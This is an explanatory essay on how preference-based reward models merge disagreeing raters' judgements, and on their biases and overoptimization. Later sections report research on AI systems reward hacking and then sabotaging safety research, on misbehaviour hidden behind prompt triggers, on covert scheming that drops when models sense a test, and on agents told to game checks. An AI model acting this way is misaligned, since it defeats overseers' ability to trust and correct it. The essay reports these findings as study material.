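Comparisons between pairs of options contain less information than ratings, but a Bradley-Terry reward model can still produce one score per option from everybody's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters disagree, these scores rank the options by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last.

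Suppose 51 of 100 judges rank three policies in the order A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. Policy A beats each rival by 51 votes to 49. But the Borda totals are 102 for A, 149 for B and 49 for C, so B comes first. If the judges compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Comparison | Judges | Best-fitting reward |
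|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model therefore predicts that two-thirds of judges prefer B to A, although a majority prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. It also argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose one.

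A defender of the Borda count could say that B is better, since every judge ranks it first or second and 49 rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over a narrow majority. Critics object that it therefore favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

That defence has a weakness in this example, because every judge ranks C directly below B. Policy C might be policy B with a longer application form. If nobody had proposed C, A would have won by 51 to 49. Adding a slightly worse copy of B puts B in front, although no judge has changed their mind about A and B. This violates Arrow's third condition. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this can easily happen in their training. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though somebody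 still has to decide which answers count as close.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair drawn equally often, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Halpern and colleagues state a more general version for options drawn independently at different rates, where an option's score depends on how often it would beat a randomly drawn rival. In the example, B comes first if C makes up more than 2 per cent of the options drawn, and A comes first if C makes up less. The winner can therefore depend on how often the designers show the judges a policy that nobody ranks first.

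Many projects replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. Policy A wins two contests, B one and C none, so using majority verdicts puts A first again.

Real reward models also can't score each option independently, because they calculate scores from features the options share. Suppose a model scores refusal letters by multiplying the number of pages by a single weight. Every officer likes a four-page letter with full reasons best, and prefers one page to two because the second page is padding. Fitting the weight to their choices makes it positive, since the longer letter wins most of the comparisons. The model then ranks two pages above one, though every officer prefers one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from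 Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can contradict a unanimous preference in this way under a wide class of training methods, including Bradley-Terry, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

The Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's 51 supporters falsely report the order A, C, B, the totals become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody gains by misreporting. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one judge at random and follows that judge's ranking. With these 100 judges, it would choose A 51 per cent of the time and B 49 per cent. This is fair to both camps over many decisions, but each decision ignores 99 of the judges.

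### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most users are from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from hearing about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 3.2 units. If the poorer students gained only 1 unit, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.6. In both cases, 80 per cent of users vote against mentioning the grant, so nobody can tell from the votes which case is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

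One comparison per person can't distinguish the two panels at the start of this section either. Asked to choose between two allocations, an indifferent panel and a sharply divided one may both split three to three. Repeating the question would help, because indifferent officers would often change their answers and committed ones wouldn't. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person reveal enough to optimise any measure of social welfare.

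Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this missing information can cost. They say that standard training serves a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices, and they compare the results with what would be best for real users on average. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably they pick the option they like more. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

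(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, and 2.07 when β is 4. With a β of 4, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 98 per cent of the time, yet average utility may still be less than half of what was possible. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably. Someone with a weak preference often picks the option she likes less, so the overall percentages depend partly on how strong people's preferences are. If nobody ever makes a mistake, the percentages show only how many people prefer each option.

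The Borda count can do about twice as badly as this limit when β is large. Nash learning reaches the limit. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average when people compare the policies' results, and it doesn't assign scores. With the 100 judges, the resulting policy always chooses A. With the three officers whose majority ranking was circular, it chooses each way of allocating flats a third of the time.

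In practice, designers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study a version of this problem that limits how extreme rewards can be. They find that the exponential distortion comes from training on comparisons of answers unlike those the original model gives. If the compared answers have the same distribution as the original model's, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. They conclude in their lay summary that the standard method "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

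This is a good defence against the claim that a single reward must serve a varied population badly on average. But a policy with a high average can still fail a minority, such as the poorer students. Average utility is also a better measure when people's interests conflict than when their principles do. Officers who think favouring local families is wrong would not accept that it becomes right because others would enjoy it more.

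### Merging grounds and merging conclusions

Judges may have to agree on reasons as well as verdicts. Suppose three reviewers all agree that the city should approve an allocation if it meets need and is lawful, and refuse it otherwise.

| | Meets need | Is lawful | Should be approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
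| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority says that the allocation meets need, that it is lawful, and that the city should refuse it. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit called it the discursive dilemma. In 2002, Pettit and Christian List proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can accept every combination of individually consistent opinions on connected questions like these, give each judge equal influence, treat all questions alike, and always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

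A weighted sum avoids the dilemma only by dropping the rule that both conditions must hold. If the reward is a fixed weight times need plus another times lawfulness, the city gets the same total whether it averages the reviewers' scores on each ground first or works out each reviewer's total first. The order matters again if the city restores the rule by multiplying the two scores, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Averaging the scores on each ground and then multiplying gives 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, while multiplying each reviewer's scores and then averaging gives 1/3. If the city approves anything above 0.4, the family gets the flat under the first method but not the second.

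If the city merges the reviewers' grounds, it can give an applicant reasons that fit its decision, but it may approve something that two of the three reviewers would refuse. If it merges their conclusions, it respects their verdicts but may refuse an applicant without a majority agreeing on any reason. If reviewer 2 is the only lawyer, the city could instead let her decide whether the allocation is lawful. It can do any of this only if it recorded the grounds, which most preference data leave out.

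### Rewards that keep disagreement visible

Some designers respond by giving different people different results. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that considers the groups each user belongs to, such as an age group or people with children. The groups may overlap, so the policy can't simply learn a separate answer for each. The method keeps a lottery over answers for every group and blends the lotteries of the user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the lotteries of all that user's groups. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, every group named in advance gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole.

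They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained the system on one simulated choice from each person in the training data, then used the ratings of held-out people to measure how satisfied each of six groups would be. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group fared worst. A distortion of 1 means the group did as well as it would have under the best single lottery for it.

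| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Coffee served at random | 1.12 |
| Groupwise method with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

The two methods that learned one answer for everybody raised average satisfaction above that of random serving but lowered it for several groups, which shows that an improvement in the average can hide losses. The study is exploratory, though, because the researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. Disagreements about coffee are also not usually about principles.

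Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method, which learns separate weights for each group, also forms the groups by putting people with similar priorities together. In a test with 15 simulated firefighters, it reproduced 96.8 per cent of their preferences, compared with 92.2 per cent for a rival method. With 28 simulated car drivers, the figures were 90.8 and 89.0 per cent. The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them, as when officers weigh safety and comfort differently. It is therefore unsuitable for officers who mean different things by "fair".

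Halpern and three co-authors propose training a small set of reward models whose weighted votes match the public's. If 70 per cent of people prefer an answer, models with 70 per cent of the total weight should prefer it too. Two models would be enough for the 100 judges, one with a weight of 0.51 that ranks A, B, C and one with a weight of 0.49 that ranks B, C, A. Together they reproduce all three percentages in the earlier table exactly, which no single Bradley-Terry reward could do.

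Another option is to keep one policy and train it for the group that does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward for each group and then maximises the smallest of the groups' expected rewards. Sen's analysis shows that this requires comparing levels between groups. Bradley-Terry scores don't support such comparisons, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores fits its choices equally well. Suppose one policy scores 3 for the first group and 4 for the second, and another scores 5 and 2. The first policy has the higher minimum, 3 against 2. If we add 4 to both of the second group's scores, the minimums become 3 and 5, and the second policy has the higher one. Designers therefore have to fix a common zero for the groups before they can tell which is worst off.

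Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. For the two panels, such a model could predict the same average of 5, with no spread for the first and a large spread for the second. The researchers tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one version of the model, the result was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two. They could tell from this drop that the raters had used different criteria.

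A designer can then train on a score from the low end of each range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. In the researchers' tests, this made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers and had little effect on how it scored helpfulness. But the spread doesn't show whether raters made mistakes, had different interests or held different principles, so a person still has to review the disputed cases. Low-end scores can also be unfair, because they would count against mentioning the Pell Grant if most users disliked it, however much it helped the rest.

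### One system for everyone

The best argument for a single merged reward is that many systems have to act for everybody at once. A café can serve each customer a different coffee, but a city can't give the same flat to Ann under her preferred rule and to Ben under his. Keeping a separate reward for each group doesn't avoid merging, because the city then needs a way to choose between the groups' policies, which is another method of merging. If its premises hold, Harsanyi's theorem even gives an argument for adding up people's utilities.

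People also accept many decisions they voted against. A councillor who loses a vote on housing policy can think the policy is wrong and still think the city should follow it. A merged reward could have the same kind of authority without representing a consensus, but only if it came from a procedure that people had reason to accept. Comparisons that raters made without knowing how anyone would combine them are a poor substitute for such a procedure. The city could also publish how the vote divided, so that the losing side knew what to challenge later.

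Merging the verdicts of many judges has to begin with deciding who takes part. Seth Baum argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers must decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and can't leave these choices to the system. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) also treats the choice of participants as one that designers should make openly.

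Small changes to a panel can change the winner. If two of the 51 judges who favour A are replaced by two who share the other camp's ranking, B beats A by 51 to 49. B then wins under every method described here except random dictatorship, which would still sometimes choose A. The college chatbot ignored poorer students because they were a minority of its customers, but that is no reason to think their needs mattered less. The system for unavoidable collisions was trained on the judgements of two raters, and nobody had authorised them to decide how strangers' cars should distribute harm.

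People can have standing to judge because a decision affects them, because they know the subject, or because others have given them the authority. In the housing case, each reason applies to a different group. Applicants know best what living without a lift is like, lawyers know what the law permits, and voters elect councillors to set priorities. If they all sat on one panel with equal votes, applicants could outvote the lawyers on a point of law, and lawyers could outvote the applicants on what it's like to climb four flights of stairs. The city could give each group its own questions, but it would have to keep the answers separate until it had checked who gave them.

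Some people with a strong claim to be heard are the hardest to recruit. If the city draws its panel from the waiting list, it will miss the blind residents who couldn't use the online form to join the list. Methods that protect the worst-off group wouldn't help these residents unless somebody had identified them as a group.

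## What a system learns from the number

Once the city has decided whose scores count and how to merge them, it can start training. Training uses the reward to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Suppose the housing system writes a refusal letter and receives a reward for it. A common method then adjusts the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by

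change = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction

The direction is the change that would make that letter more likely in reply to that request. The reward determines only whether the system moves forwards or backwards along that direction, and how far. If the letter was both polite and honest about the reasons for the refusal, a high reward makes both politeness and honesty more likely, even if the officer who scored it cared only about honesty.

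Earlier training matters too. Developers of language models usually penalise a model for moving far from the version they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result of such training in the ideal case:

new probability = original probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts compared with the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and letters that give reasons earn 2 points more than letters that don't. A system that originally gave reasons in 50 per cent of its letters ends up giving them in 88 per cent. A system that started at 10 per cent ends up at 45 per cent, even though the rewards were the same.

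### What raises and lowers a score

The reward usually comes from a reward model, and researchers can find out what affects its scores by changing one feature of an answer at a time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write two versions of an answer, one with more of the feature and otherwise much the same. Three people then judged each pair. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges in 39.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Three judgements per pair is not many, but careless judging alone is unlikely to push disagreement above 50 per cent.

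This may come from a slight preference for jargon in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, that preference by itself corresponds to a score gap of about 0.18. The gap is negligible next to a real difference in quality, but when two answers are otherwise alike, the one with jargon always scores higher, so a system in training can gain reward each time it uses jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost, which reduced disagreement with people to 32.5 per cent.

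Removing a bias can also create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. An old model could hardly distinguish the short correct answer from the wrong one, but it usually scored the long correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards long answers, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored the short wrong answer above the long correct one.

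All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Between two wrong answers, the models scored the confident one higher. Sarkar's rubric for financial advice rewards candour about uncertainty, but a reward model with this bias would train a system not to express uncertainty. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguished, say, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracting it. This method didn't work for flattery, perhaps because no single pattern represents it.

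A reward model can also learn to penalise a word because it often appears in answers that raters rejected for other reasons. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, between about 128,000 and 256,000 words and word fragments, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models ranked ordinary names for minority groups near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes. The researchers think the likely cause is that these names appear often in rejected answers. If so, the models learned to mark down the names of groups when raters were objecting to insults against them. A city whose officers rejected letters that demeaned disabled applicants could likewise end up with a reward model that penalises any mention of disability, including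 an offer of a step-free flat.

The same researchers compared the models with a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. A model and the website's users ranked about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models did so for about 78%. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, and the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users are an imperfect standard because they were volunteers who saw pictures and could ask for more context, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 6,000 places.

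Average scores can hide such problems. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, turned existing tests of bias, safety and morality into pairs of answers and ran them on 27 reward models. Leading models favoured sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypes about gender and occupation. These tendencies nearly cancelled out in the total score, making the models look neutral. Across 24 models, higher scores on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, went with higher accuracy on the moral and safety questions (a correlation of 0.80) but with a slightly weaker tendency to avoid gender stereotypes (−0.37).

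### Values from earlier training

Developers build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and training it further on people's choices. The starting model also seems to influence the reward model's values. In the one-word test, one developer's reward model built on Google's Gemma put "love" near the top, while another it built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" there.

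Christian and colleagues (2026) examined this difference with lists of words that psychologists use for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual achievement (with words like "success"), and communion, which covers relationships (with words like "friends"). In 27 positive versions of the question, such as the one about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. In 27 negative versions, such as one about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, which fits the same difference in values. The original language models differed in the same way before anyone trained them on preferences.

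The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings, changing only the starting model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Around 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma but didn't close the gap with a third family, Qwen. Another team's models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

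Asking for the greatest thing ever in one word is a narrow test, and a housing system would be trained on different questions. The experiment is still good evidence that a reward model's scores depend on more than its raters' choices, because the choices were the same in both cases and the learned scores were different. A city that buys a reward model therefore also gets some values that none of its raters expressed. More comparisons reduce this effect, but most cities would struggle to collect 100,000 of them.

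### The same reward with different instructions

The wording around a training example can matter as much as the reward. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task, for example by tricking the program that checks the work. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming rewards, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

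They then repeated the training with instructions that said cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and still received the reward for it, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. A plausible explanation is that the reward reinforced doing something forbidden in the first case and something allowed in the second. The equality officer would draw the same distinction between a colleague who breaks a rule and one who has permission to depart from it. The reward was the same in both training runs, so the model could only have learned the difference from the instructions.

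Adding such instructions is called *inoculation prompting*, and it also works when a system learns from examples without any reward. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on computer code with security flaws. Such training can make a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. When the training examples included an instruction to act as a malicious assistant, the trained model behaved normally under ordinary instructions.

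But the model had still learned the behaviour. Telling it to be evil easily brought the behaviour back, and telling it that it writes secure code did so to some degree. The training instruction had become something like a trigger for the behaviour, and other instructions could set it off too. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide misbehaviour behind triggers of this kind. This complicates the reply that a reward only has to produce right conduct, because a city that tests its system only with everyday requests could miss bad conduct that a slightly different request would bring out.

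### When a score comes under pressure

A score can track a value well in ordinary cases but stop doing so once a system searches for high scores. Suppose one in a thousand possible refusal letters is useless but contains a phrase that happens to earn a huge score. If the city checks 100 letters, it has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of these. A system that drafts 10 letters and sends the highest-scoring one will send a useless letter about 1 per cent of the time, while one that drafts 5,000 will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. The scoring is the same in both cases, but drafting more letters makes the system much more likely to produce one that is scored wrongly. Training has a similar effect because it tries many answers and reinforces the ones that score well.

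Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they selected answers using a small model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. For the method of drafting many answers and keeping the best, they found that the improvement by the large model's standard was roughly

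improvement = d × (a − b × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and a and b are constants. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the improvement peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero when d is 10. A designer who sees only the small model's score has no way of knowing when to stop.

*BiasReducer* (2026) connects the audits to what a system learns, noting that the system may end up optimising for length or confidence instead of better answers when those features earn the reward.

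A score can be hard to inflate and still be a bad target. Tsymbalov and colleagues report a recent example, in which they told their data-analysis agents to maximise their reward in two versions of a test. The reward rose by only 0.003 and 0.014, while the quality of the finished work on the hidden test data fell by 0.050 and 0.039, on a scale where 0 matches a trivial solution and 1 matches a strong reference solution. In 120 further runs, agents told to game the checks lowered both their reward and the quality of their work. The losses are modest, and they came from instructions alone, because nobody trained the agents on the reward.

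### People who steer by the score

Something similar can happen to the people who give the scores. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture in a 2024 paper of that name. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts basing their decisions on that version instead. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to improve their health and end up caring about their daily step count, even when a rest or a swim would do them more good.

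Nguyen argues that people who adopt an institution's measure as their own goal let the institution decide what matters in their lives, a problem that goes beyond inaccuracy. Because the institution designs the measure for many people in different situations to use and compare, it can't suit any one of them closely. Simple targets do have advantages, and a step counter gets some people walking who otherwise wouldn't. Nguyen's worry applies most clearly when someone can no longer question whether the target still serves its purpose.

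The drift can pass through several organisations. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for a recommender system, "daily active users" for the company that runs it and quarterly revenue for the market.

Suppose the city's managers begin to judge officers by the average equity score in their districts. The equality officer, who used to decide whether an allocation was fair and then pick a number to match, might now ask what it would take to get a 7. If her later scores become training data, the reward model will learn from judgements that the form has already shaped. Comparing its predictions with her scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two would agree more closely than before.

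### Keeping judgements in words

Giving the system the judgement in words preserves more information. A choice between two letters conveys at most one bit, while a person can explain in a sentence which passage was wrong and why. People can also argue about the reasons. Edelman and colleagues imagine one group that defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another that would limit harmful speech to protect human dignity. Records of their preferences show only that the groups rank two things differently, which makes the disagreement look like a matter of taste.

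Designers have tried three main ways of using words in training, and each usually includes a step that produces a number.

| Method | What stays in words | Where it becomes a number |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The items and the guidance for the grader | When the grader marks each item, and when someone adds up the marks |
| Written constitution | The principles, and answers rewritten to fit them | When a judge picks the better of two answers |
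| Training on reasons | The reasoning in the training examples | When a grader scores the system's own answers |

Sarkar's rubric is typical of the first. An explanation of why an answer only partly met a principle may be useful to a human reader, but only the score of 0.6 goes into the reward.

Anthropic introduced the second method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model first uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trains on the new versions. This stage doesn't need a single score, because the model learns from every word of the rewritten answer. In the next stage, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and a reward model learns from these picks. The principle influences each pick, but the record of picks doesn't show how. Spizzirri adds that an instruction to be helpful and harmless contains a conflict it doesn't resolve,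 so the judge still has to decide each case.

OpenAI uses a version of the third method, called deliberative alignment. The model studies examples of recalling a written policy and reasoning about how it applies, then trains on rewards from a judge that is given the policy. Rewarding reasons has a weakness, because a grader can see only the explanation. Spizzirri notes that a system can produce clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, and a high score reinforces these as much as faithful ones.

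The right wording in the prompt clearly helps a reward model score accurately. In one of Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, the model should give the more pleasant of two situations a higher score. When the prompt was a standard question that didn't mention pleasantness, the five models they studied most closely were right 42 to 59 per cent of the time on the ordinary version of the test. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, they were right 69 to 79 per cent of the time. On everyday moral judgements, one model's accuracy rose from 39 to 99.6 per cent after a similar change. That model could evidently already tell the options apart, but its score didn't reflect the difference until the prompt specified what to judge. These results are evidence for stating the criterion, but not for explaining the reasons behind it.

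Rubrics can also improve what a system learns. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained language models on medical questions using a separate list of criteria for each question. In the best case, this raised scores on a health benchmark by more than a quarter compared with rewards from a judge that gave one overall grade. But the training and the benchmark were both medical, so the gain doesn't show that the criteria would help in unfamiliar kinds of cases.

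The best evidence about how models behave in new situations comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers taught models written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information, and how to reason with those principles. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent after.

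That is a large improvement, and it extended to situations that nobody had scored. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition reduced covert action, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Comparing the same model before and after training also can't show how much the reasons added to the examples of good conduct that came with them.

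Written principles can also work outside the reward. In Sarkar's design, the principles that guide the grader also guide a filter, which blocks certain answers, passes the question to a human and records which principle applied. On 12 test tasks with a very simple system, the filter raised the share of questions needing a human that were passed to one from none to two-thirds, and cut unsafe answers from 33 to 8 per cent. In the two later pilots with a language model, the filter never intervened, even though the model failed to pass on some of the questions meant for a human. One of the principles requires proper sourcing, but the filter checked only whether an answer cited any provision, and the model always cited one.
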